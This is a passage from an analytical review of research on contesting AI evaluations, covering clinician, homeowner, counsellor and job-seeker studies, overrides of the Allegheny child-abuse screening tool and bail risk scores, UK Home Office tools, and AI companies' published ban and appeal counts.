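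The clinicians handled the disagreement sensibly by collecting more evidence instead of obeying or ignoring the prediction. The hospital allowed the team to show them predictions only after they had decided on further treatment, which may have helped.

However, the graph shows when the model predicted a high risk, not why. When the third infant's risk rose near the end of the video, the clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own. They were guessing that the fist had affected the model. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such guesses can make clinicians think the software reasons as they do, and so trust it too much. They also warn that clinicians who disagree with the software may assume they have missed something, as the specialist at first did with the eighth infant.

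Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as Miller's hypothesis-driven support, although the software still gives one overall verdict and no evidence against that verdict. The graph also isn't fully contestable, because a clinician who thinks the fist is a coincidence can't exclude those five seconds and get a new prediction.

The study also measured success by whether clinicians trusted and used the predictions. About nine out of ten infants in this screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so software that always predicted a low risk would agree with good clinicians most of the time. Sporsem and colleagues do not report whether the eighth infant turned out to have the condition. Two of the paper's four authors were also informants, and one of them may profit if the hospital and university bring the software to market.

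The failed first step raises doubts about most other research on this subject, which consists of asking people what they need. Even these clinicians, who were experienced experts, could name what they wanted only after a prediction had surprised them.

### A warning letter about a holiday rental

A person who receives an unfavourable decision may know nothing about the system, but she knows the facts of her own life. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each received a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of renting illegally, after an investigation that used an AI system. The letter was a first warning, but it mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to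 object by phone.

The researchers based the story on software that Amsterdam had designed to estimate which reports of illegal rentals were most likely to be true, but had not put into use by January 2024. After discussing the letter, participants saw an information sheet about the system, including the features that had raised their own risk score. The street code had added 3.87, an anonymous report 2.5 and the floor area 0.63.

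Everyone's first priority was to learn why the system had flagged them, and this list did not satisfy them. One participant asked the city to "tell me the things I have actually missed" and to stop giving him numbers. The list breaks the evaluation into components, as a contestable explanation should, but an owner can't do much with them. For example, she can't dispute her address, and although the street's code may well be correlated with illegal renting, it doesn't show that she has broken a rule.

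Participants wanted a justification that included the rule and the evidence that they had broken it. They could then work out which of three situations they were in. If they had broken the rule, they would accept the warning. If they had rented the home out legally, they could produce the licence. If they had not rented it out at all, they would have to prove that no rental had taken place. Some participants began to question the system itself only in this last situation.

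Of these replies, producing the licence best fits Freiesleben and colleagues' grounds for reversing a decision.

More technical information helped only some people. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use that knowledge in an objection. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the weights, the choice of features and how the developers had built the model. If a city publishes such details, it will mostly help people who already know how to contest its decisions.

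Participants also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job. One wanted the city's employees to contest the AI "before they send you the letter". Another suggested that the city call the owner first, explain the suspicion, discuss whether it was a mistake and, if it was, stop the system from flagging the same person again. A few wanted compensation for the time spent on an objection. Asking the city to do better work is reasonable, but a city that relied only on its own checks would miss whatever only the owner knows.

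The sample was small, and its members were unusually well equipped to contest a decision. Thirteen of the 21 participants had a background in computer science, engineering or law, and the researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts and posters at their institution. All of them had a home to rent out. If they found a list of weighted features useless, a benefit claimant in debt probably would too, but she may also have needs that none of them mentioned.

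### Help from someone who knows the procedure

Many participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study wanted a third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask the city questions for them. Some wanted to find other people whom the system had wrongly flagged. One said he wouldn't try to discredit the AI if he were the only person he knew who had received a letter, but that a group of recipients could.

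In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for social counsellors, who already do part of the work of contesting decisions. Counsellors help clients deal with welfare agencies, so they are neither the decision-maker nor the evaluated person. The study concerned a system for detecting welfare fraud. The researchers first analysed what information counsellors need, then turned those needs into requirements for the interface, and finally designed and evaluated rough and detailed versions of it.

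The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure, along with tools for exploring the model's predictions. Such a tool could, for example, show a counsellor what happens to a client's risk score if the model uses the income she declared instead of the income in last year's tax record. The explanations suggested grounds for contesting a decision and made it easier for counsellors to discuss the case with the client.

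Counsellors insisted that explanations be short, easy to understand and careful about their emotional effect on clients. Researchers can easily overlook this last requirement in a laboratory, where participants have not been accused of fraud. Conversational explanations, which let users ask follow-up questions, gave counsellors more freedom to find out what they wanted to know, but they still considered human intervention crucial to the process.

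Unlike a client, a counsellor can learn the procedure once and use it for many people, and she may notice when several clients have the same problem. But a design study can't show whether she would choose the right objections. If the interface suggests a reason that sounds strong but has no bearing on the result, she could use the client's only appeal on it. The welfare agency would also have to accept the objection, and the counsellor's interface can't make it do so.

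### Appeals that did not make decisions seem fairer

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether people think better of a decision if they can appeal it. Their large online experiment dealt with content moderation, the process by which platforms remove posts or suspend accounts, and compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs improved people's ratings of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their own feeling of control.

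One possible reason is that participants used their appeals to dispute the decision and also to object to the purpose of content moderation, the use of automation, and inconsistency across the system. An appeal form may get one post restored, but it can't resolve the objection that no machine should be judging posts. The quotation in the paper's title also expresses doubt that the platform will take any notice, and a better form would not remove that doubt.

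In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used design workshops to collect users' proposals, which called for better representation of users, better communication and more compassion. The paper opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it required people to use their real names. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong, so a fuller explanation would have told him little. He presumably needed someone at Facebook to accept that this was his name.

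A different experiment found that appeals do help. Mireia Yurrita, who later led the holiday-rental interviews, and her colleagues tested how explanations, human oversight and appeals affect how fair people consider an automated loan decision. The results were published in 2023 and are included in her dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025). Explanations and appeals improved people's ratings of how well the bank had informed them and how fair its procedure was. There was no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

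The loan experiment and the moderation experiment differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results conflict. People may expect a bank to take an appeal more seriously than a social media platform would. The questions the researchers asked may also matter. A person can think a bank's procedure is fair because it includes an appeal and still think its decision about her was unfair.

### Why people prefer a human reviewer

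Participants in the holiday-rental interviews generally wanted a human to review their objection. They thought a person could answer unusual questions and deal with grey areas, while an AI reviewer would be unable to change the result. They also wanted the reviewer to be empathetic, and many wanted the reviewer to be an expert in AI.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a favourable outcome, and that they see a human as easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

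People may want a conversation to be understood or to influence the decision, and these motives have different effects on errors. The student whose essay the software misread needs a teacher who will listen to her explain what her paragraph meant. A student who ignored opposing views and deserved his 1 would also like a teacher who listens, especially a lenient one. Both would tell a researcher that they prefer human review, so we can't tell from their preference whether human review would result in fewer wrong marks.

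Organisations that comment on AI policy have a similar preference. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an earlier analysis led by Lyons, examined submissions to a consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework. The submissions emphasised human review, but few addressed whether existing review procedures, which are meant to find human errors and biases, would work for algorithmic decisions. A reviewer who is used to asking whether an official was careless or prejudiced may not know what to ask about a model, or whether to rely on the information it used.

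This preference is harder to reconcile with the loan experiment, in which human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. Yurrita Semperena therefore studied human intervention again, using interviews followed by a large quantitative study, and this time it did improve perceived fairness. People's views of it depended on who the decision-maker was, the type of model and where the data came from. She also found it useful to ask how able, well-meaning and honest the decision-maker seemed to them. Human oversight doesn't seem to reassure people much unless they know something about the person providing it.

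### Whether people value an appeal because it corrects errors

If people want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the system in each pair that they would rather be evaluated by.

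The researchers randomly varied six features of each system, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices on average.

| Change in the hiring system | Increase in the probability of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
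| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Suppose an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, it would help 5 if the system wrongly rejects 10%, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30%. An applicant who cares only about the result should value the appeal about three times as much in the second case. If people's choices followed that pattern, with the observed average of 15.6 points as the midpoint, the effect of the appeal would rise from about 8 points to about 23.

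The value of an appeal hardly changed with the error rate. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to treat any change of less than 5 points across the whole range of error rates as negligible. The change for an appeal was clearly within that limit and would also have met a limit of 3 points. The values of the audit and of a human evaluation from the start also changed by less than 5 points. Human involvement in the decision did not meet this test, but the data did not support the prediction that its value would rise with the error rate.

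Nearly all participants (92%) correctly reported afterwards that the error rate had varied, and a lower rate strongly affected their choices, so they had not simply overlooked it. They may have added up each system's good features without considering how one affects another, which would be understandable in a survey that, judging by the pay, took about five minutes. They also had no information about how well the appeal worked. An applicant could reasonably expect an employer who wrongly rejects 30% of good candidates to be careless about appeals too, in which case more errors would not make the appeal much more useful.

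Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedures partly for their own sake. The results for human involvement support this. When AI screens applicants first and a human decides among those who pass, anyone the AI wrongly rejects never reaches the human. People liked this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human decides with the AI's suggestions. They apparently wanted a human decision-maker even when that person couldn't correct the AI's rejections.

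### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

The interviews and surveys provide some evidence that people want reasons, human contact and accurate decisions. People want to know which rule they broke and what the evidence is, and to be able to reply to a person. Job seekers cared as much about wrongful rejections as about having a human decide. But none of these studies checked whether the people who felt most fairly treated were more likely to get a wrong decision corrected.

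Older research gives reasons to doubt it. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the psychologist Allan Lind and his colleagues, which found that people consider a procedure fairer if they can express their view, even when it is too late to affect the decision. They also cite a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much.

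Letting people make changes can even please them while making decisions worse. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision completely. Keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the decisions less accurate. The majority preference for the algorithm also shows how much people's answers depend on what they are asked. These participants were choosing where to get recommendations, while Wang and colleagues' job seekers were choosing who would judge them.

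Organisations have their own reasons to care whether people feel fairly treated. According to work by Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studies legal authority, cited by Yurrita and colleagues, people are more likely to comply and cooperate with authorities whose procedures they consider fair. A city could therefore benefit from giving homeowners a friendly official to call, even if she never withdrew a warning. A satisfaction survey might show that homeowners liked talking to her, but not whether she corrected any errors.

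## Records of professionals overriding deployed systems

An organisation that uses evaluative AI seldom knows which results are wrong, and may only have a log of how often its staff overrode them. A vendor can cite a low override rate as proof that the system is accurate, and a critic can cite it as proof that nobody is checking the system.

Suppose three benefit offices use software to approve or refuse claims, and the officials in each office override 5 results out of 100.

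| Office | Wrong results before review | What the officials override | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | All 5 wrong results | 0 |
| B | 20 | 5 of the 20 wrong results | 15 |
| C | 5 | 5 results picked at random | 9.5 on average |

The three logs look identical. The officials in office C usually replace five correct results with wrong ones and correct no errors, because only one result in 20 was wrong to begin with.

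To tell these offices apart, someone has to find out which results were wrong. An office can mix test cases with known answers into the real ones, but officials may recognise them and take more care with them. It can also ask a second official to re-decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's result or the first decision. This works only if the second official judges well, and even trained raters barely agreed on some of CORE-MI's scores.

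A study can also judge an override by what happens afterwards, but the decision often changes or hides the outcome. VioGén, a system used by Spanish police, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer can raise the risk level it gives. If the woman then gets more protection and nobody attacks her, the protection may have prevented an attack, or the officer may have overestimated the danger. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial.

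A child welfare agency in Pennsylvania accidentally showed professionals wrong scores in real cases. This is the cleanest way to test how they respond to a system's errors, but no agency could ethically do it on purpose when children's safety is at stake.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. They decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which calculates a risk score from county records, including earlier child welfare cases, criminal history and use of public benefits.

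The AFST uses two models. One estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home after an investigation, and the other estimates how likely it is that someone will call about the child again. Each estimate becomes a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the AFST labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still screen out the call if a supervisor approves.

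After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to add or remove the mandatory label. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. They could do this only because the county disclosed the fault, and they say such faults are disclosed much less often than they occur.

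Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, and the AFST came into use about halfway through that period. They left out calls that the law required the agency to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether workers used the tool at all. The overall share of calls screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it can. But the workers chose different calls: among those that would get the mandatory label based on the correct records, they screened in 58% before the AFST was introduced and 71% after.

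The workers also did better than the scores they saw. They overrode the mandatory screen-in label on 43% of the calls that had it by mistake, compared with 34% of all calls that had it. If we treat a mistaken label as a wrong evaluation, this implies a sensitivity of at least 0.24, or about 0.5 if half of the labels were mistaken. These figures are low, similar to those of the lay people who priced houses. The comparison is rough, however, because a correctly calculated label can still be a bad reason to investigate a particular family.

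The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When a call should have had the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to screen it in whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

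They were not as good at protecting families from scores that were too high. In the highest band, they were clearly less likely to investigate a family whose score was inflated, but in the lower bands, an inflated score made little difference to how they treated the call.

### What the workers had besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can recognise an algorithm's errors and override them. The data show that the workers didn't follow the scores blindly, but the workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A worker who listened to the call and read the family's file could have decided whether to investigate without giving the score much thought. Her decisions would then match the correct score better than the displayed one, because the correct score summarises the file she read.

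The change in 2016 shows that the workers didn't always ignore the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). They may have relied on it when the call and the file contained little information, and on their own reading of the case when they had more. Choosing between the two in this way protects children just as well as spotting a wrong score, but it takes a different skill.

The workers also managed this without a contestable explanation. The AFST gave them a number, without reasons or any of the facts it had used. But they had the call itself and access to the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They were more like a teacher who has the whole essay than one who has five sub-scores.

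De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the facts could have helped or hurt. A worker who saw "0 previous investigations" for a family she knew well might have reported the error, and the county could have fixed it for everyone. Or she might have trusted the summary, stopped opening the file, and so missed more children at risk. The records don't show which is more likely, because no worker had such a display.

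The first possibility matters because overriding scores one call at a time didn't fix the software. If the AFST had let workers dispute the zeros as well as override the scores, a supervisor who saw the same complaint several times in a week might have suspected a fault in the database.

The order of work may also have helped. *Responsible Machine Learning in Child Welfare and Digital Mental Health* (Stapleton, 2025) describes how the caseworker gathers information, assesses the child's safety and recommends a decision before running the AFST. A supervisor then reviews the report and the score together and makes the final decision. The caseworker therefore forms her first view without the score, although the supervisor can still fixate on it.

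The workers in the 2020 study had also learned to screen calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired after the AFST was introduced would do as well. This gap in the evidence matters to any agency that expects its staff to keep catching errors, because in ten years it may have few employees who have ever done the job unaided.

### Whether the overrides were right

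De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigations, because a decision that matches the correct score can still be wrong. For calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had good reason to investigate the first group.

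Across all investigations, the share that led to a new case rose from 18% before the AFST to 21% after it, and the share that the agency connected to an already open case rose from 19% to 23%. These figures cover only families that were investigated, so they don't include calls that workers wrongly screened out.

Stapleton reports a less flattering comparison from a study first published in 2022 with Hao-Fei Cheng and other colleagues. They used county data from the AFST's first two years to compare the workers' decisions with what the AFST would have decided alone. They also watched workers use the tool and interviewed them about it.

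The AFST alone was more accurate than the workers at predicting the two outcomes it was trained to predict, so on that measure their overrides lowered accuracy overall. The outcomes were whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years of screening in a call, and whether someone would call again within two years of the agency screening one out.

But the interviews suggested that workers were trying to do something other than predict those outcomes. For example, a neighbour might call about a family with a thick file because the children are playing outside without coats. The AFST may correctly predict that somebody will call again, and the supervisor may still be right that this call doesn't need an investigation. Her override would count as an error if scored as a prediction, but it may be the right decision. Conversely, a child in a family with no records may be in danger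 tonight.

This makes overrides of the AFST harder to evaluate than a teacher's changes to an essay score, where the teacher and the scoring system are at least supposed to assess the same thing. Before anyone can say whether hotline workers improve on the AFST, the county has to decide whether the aim is to predict removals, find children in immediate danger, or offer help to families that would benefit from it.

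The override rate depends on how researchers count. Stapleton reports that supervisors screened out 21.0% of the children who had the mandatory label, while De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that workers screened out 34% of the labelled cases. The two studies cover different periods, and a call about four siblings can count as one case or as four children. Quoting only the lower figure would make the hotline look more deferential to its software than quoting only the higher one.

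### Overrides and race

American child welfare agencies investigate Black families more often than white ones, and critics of the AFST feared that it would make this worse. The study that Stapleton describes found that the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates was smaller when workers decided with the AFST than it would have been if the AFST had decided alone. The gap was also somewhat smaller than before the AFST was introduced. In the interviews, workers described weighing the whole situation and allowing for factors the tool couldn't account for.

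De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that after the launch, the screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the rate rose for both groups and didn't vary with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood. According to Stapleton's summary, an evaluation that the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found that the AFST reduced the racial gap in screen-in rates but possibly widened the gap in accuracy.

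A smaller gap in screen-in rates doesn't prove that the decisions were fairer. The agency could narrow the gap by investigating more white families unnecessarily, or by failing to investigate when Black children need a visit. Stapleton acknowledges that a difference in need could justify a difference in rates.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that compared workers who could see an algorithm's risk score with workers who couldn't. Access to the score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of children with low scores. One explanation in the paper is that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

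The workers in Allegheny County seem to have made decisions less unequal than they would have been under the algorithm alone, and in the experiment workers' decisions seem to have become less unequal because they saw the algorithm's score. Both can be true, because if the workers and the algorithm have different biases, each can offset some of the other's. However, the workers in the experiment were keen to reduce racial inequality, and *Better Together* recommends testing whether the result holds among workers with other beliefs and training.

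### Judges who depart from risk scores

Research on judges suggests that this does not always happen. In many American courts, software estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Reformers hoped that judges who saw low scores would send fewer people to jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that found the scores had no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendations.

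In a 2019 study, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in Kentucky bail decisions grew after judges began using risk scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the study, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stapleton adds that the judges' decisions were also more unequal than the recommendations would have been on their own.

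Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. This can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose the software recommends releasing 100 defendants in each of two counties, and the judges do the following:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share the judges release | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
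|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 72 | 18 |
| County 2 | 20 | 80 | 70% | 14 | 56 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 80% | 86 | 74 |

Overall, judges release 86% of white defendants and 74% of Black defendants, although the rates are equal within each county. A report that the state's judges override 20% of recommendations would not show the gap or its cause. The state would need to break its log down by county, judge and race, and then find out which releases and detentions were right.

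It is hard to say why overrides narrowed a gap in Pittsburgh and widened one in Kentucky. The Pittsburgh hotline workers had detailed records and a supervisor who reviewed their decisions, but the two places also differ in their laws, software and type of decision. The comparison does show that letting people override a system doesn't by itself protect against discrimination, since overrides can widen a gap as well as narrow it.

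Judges in Maryland received recommended sentences that sometimes contained mistakes, as the hotline's scores did, but people made these mistakes, not software. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research which found that the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The hotline workers also handled errors in one direction better, but in their case it was scores that were too low. An organisation that tests its reviewers should therefore plant errors in both directions.

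### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Override rates also depend on how much effort overriding takes. The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), that recommends the next action for officials to consider in a migrant's case. Officials can accept or reject each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop an official with a backlog and targets to meet from simply accepting whatever the tool recommends.

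The Home Office gives a different account in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. It says there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and it encourages staff to reject any that are inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how officials behave.

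These accounts are compatible on the main point, because a manager can sincerely encourage staff to reject bad recommendations and still give them a form that makes rejecting them slower.

An official who has to justify every rejection in writing will probably want stronger evidence of an error before rejecting a recommendation, like the essay reviewer who caught half as many errors after someone persuaded her to object less. With the numbers from that example, the official might reject 5 recommendations out of 100 instead of 15, though neither she nor the software has become better at judging cases.

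As in that example, she would make fewer errors in total but would accept 7 of the 10 wrong recommendations instead of 4. If the recommendation is to take enforcement action, a migrant may suffer for the Home Office's mistake, while a wrong rejection may only delay the Home Office's work. Whether the written reason is worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the rejection rate doesn't measure.

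A tired official may go further and stop reading the cases, since she can accept them all without explaining anything. Her sensitivity would then be zero. If she occasionally rejected a case to avoid looking careless, her log could still look like that of a careful official with good software.

The time limits could push the rate in the same direction. After the shorter limit has passed, an official can still change a rejection to an acceptance, but not an acceptance to a rejection. Late changes of mind would then only add acceptances to the log, however often officials regretted accepting.

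Professionals don't always rubber-stamp a system's output when overriding it takes more effort than accepting it. Allegheny County's supervisors also had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory label, yet they overrode it for about a fifth of the labelled children. They may have had better information than the Home Office's officials, more time, or less to fear from their managers, but we can't tell without comparable records from both places.

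Asking officials to explain their overrides can also show the Home Office what to fix, for instance if they keep writing that the tool has missed a pending appeal. The simplest way to keep this benefit without favouring acceptance would be to ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances as well. That might also make officials more careful, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on automation when they had to answer for their decisions.

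The Home Office says it checks its data and rules every year by taking a random sample. Such a check can show whether a rule works as intended. To show whether officials accept and reject the right recommendations, the sample would have to include both accepted and rejected recommendations, and someone would have to decide those cases again without seeing the first official's decision.

Privacy International and the Home Office still disagree about what IPIC does. Privacy International says that the training materials mention bail conditions and deportations, while the Home Office insists that the tool only suggests which cases to work on next. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used for reviewing electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page complaint accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" to get officials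 to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) includes the manuals and a training guide as attachments. The Home Office has redacted parts of these documents, but outsiders can still use them to examine how the screens are designed.

### Staff who saw errors and had nowhere to report them

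A log may also contain few disputes because the organisation has given its staff no way to raise them. The Home Office had this problem with Helios, a watchlist system it introduced at the border in October 2024. Helios doesn't score anyone, so it isn't evaluative AI, but its records are input facts of the kind that people need to be able to correct.

Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Under Helios, border staff had to report mistakes to the owner of the original record, but they had no proper channel for this. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, managers told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change anything. Meanwhile, officers could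 wrongly detain travellers for extra checks.

The Home Office later gave border staff a temporary system for reporting errors. By March 2026 they had used it more than 6,500 times, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. If each report concerned one record, about three quarters of the reports led to a removal, and some of the rest may still have been pending.

This is good evidence for premise 4 of the argument for contestable explanations, that someone can check a disputed component. Border staff disputed specific facts, someone compared them with the source, and a large majority of the disputes seem to have been justified. It is weaker evidence about judgements such as sub-scores, for which there may be no source to check. It also doesn't show how many wrong records the staff missed.

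When software marks essays, therapy sessions or customer calls, the log has to record changes to individual scores as well as to the overall result. Suppose a teacher raises an essay's score for handling opposing views from 1 to 3 and lowers its score for structure from 4 to 2. The mean of the five scores stays at 3.4 and the student still fails, so a school that logs only final marks will record no override.

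If the school keeps each original score, each new score and the teacher's reason for the change, it can see which scores she disagreed with, but not whether she was right. To check that, a second teacher would have to mark the same two criteria without seeing the software's scores or the first teacher's. The second teacher should also mark some work whose scores the first teacher left unchanged, because otherwise the school would only find errors that someone had already suspected.

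## Records of appeals by the people evaluated

A teacher who disagrees with the software can change the mark herself, but a student has to ask someone else to change it. Several organisations publish how many people make appeals like this and how many succeed. These counts cover millions of real decisions, far more than any experiment, but they almost never show how many of the original decisions were wrong.

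### Banned accounts at an AI company

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Its published figures start with the second half of 2024, which it reported in February 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
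|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The number of appeals per ban hardly changed, but the reversal rate tripled. Perhaps more of the bans were wrong, the reviewers became more lenient, or the company banned a different mix of accounts. Anthropic's August 2025 update mentions only bans for breaking its Usage Policy, while its January 2026 update also mentions its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. This change in wording can't fully explain the higher reversal rate, because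 the rate was still only 3.3% in the first figures published with the new wording.

The 10.6% is also approximate. Some of the 42,000 reversals may be for appeals from 2025, and some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been unanswered when the period ended. According to Anthropic's help page, replies are taking longer than normal.

If every reversal was right, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be almost anywhere between the two, or higher if reviewers rejected many valid appeals. Spammers may open new accounts instead of appealing, in which case unappealed bans would be correct more often than appealed ones. To narrow the range, Anthropic would have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including unappealed ones.

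The counts also don't show how many of the bans a human reviewed. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), versions of Claude called classifiers look for policy violations as people use the service. These classifiers are evaluative AI, but their flags don't necessarily lead directly to bans.

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts. The notice, which NDTV quotes, said that automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations and that Anthropic's team had reviewed them, but the quoted passage doesn't say what the signals were. Molina, who complained publicly on the company's behalf, later wrote that Anthropic had restored access and that the ban was apparently a false positive.

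If the notice was accurate, a human reviewer had already approved the mistaken ban. Molina could dispute only the ban as a whole, because the notice gave him no specific part of the decision to check. Tom's Hardware reports that he objected to having a web form as the only way to appeal, and that other users claimed they had been filling it in for months without result. He had also complained on social media, so we can't tell whether the form or the publicity got the accounts restored.

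### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not of bans or appeals. OpenAI reports complaints by users in the European Union in separate spreadsheets, and warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that such data may not be comparable between services. Anthropic's totals also aren't limited to the EU, so an EU count would be a poor match for them.

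According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* on 2024, trained staff typically review the violations that can lead to a ban. Software tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and OpenAI may close the account if the violations continue. A human reviews appeals. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) still describes both automated tools and human review, and the tools now include reasoning models.

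The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules for such services.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 evaluations and 100 of them are wrong. Thirty-five people appeal, 20 with wrong results and 15 with correct ones. The reviewer reverses 10 of the wrong results and none of the correct ones, so appeals correct 10 of the 100 errors. The reversal rate is 29% (10 of 35), while the software's error rate is 10% (100 of 1,000).

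Someone who mistakes the reversal rate for the error rate will overestimate the software's error rate almost threefold. A vendor could also make the error rate look like a tenth of its true value by pointing out that appeals changed only 1% of all results. Readers could misinterpret Anthropic's figures of 10.6% and 0.37% in the same two ways.

The reversal rate also depends on how hard it is to appeal. Suppose the organisation starts asking for documents that take an afternoon to collect, so only 12 people appeal. Or suppose a language model drafts an appeal for anyone who wants one, and 240 people appeal. In both cases, the reviewer still reverses half of the wrong results that reach her and none of the right ones.

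| | Appeals | Appeals against wrong results | Results corrected | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
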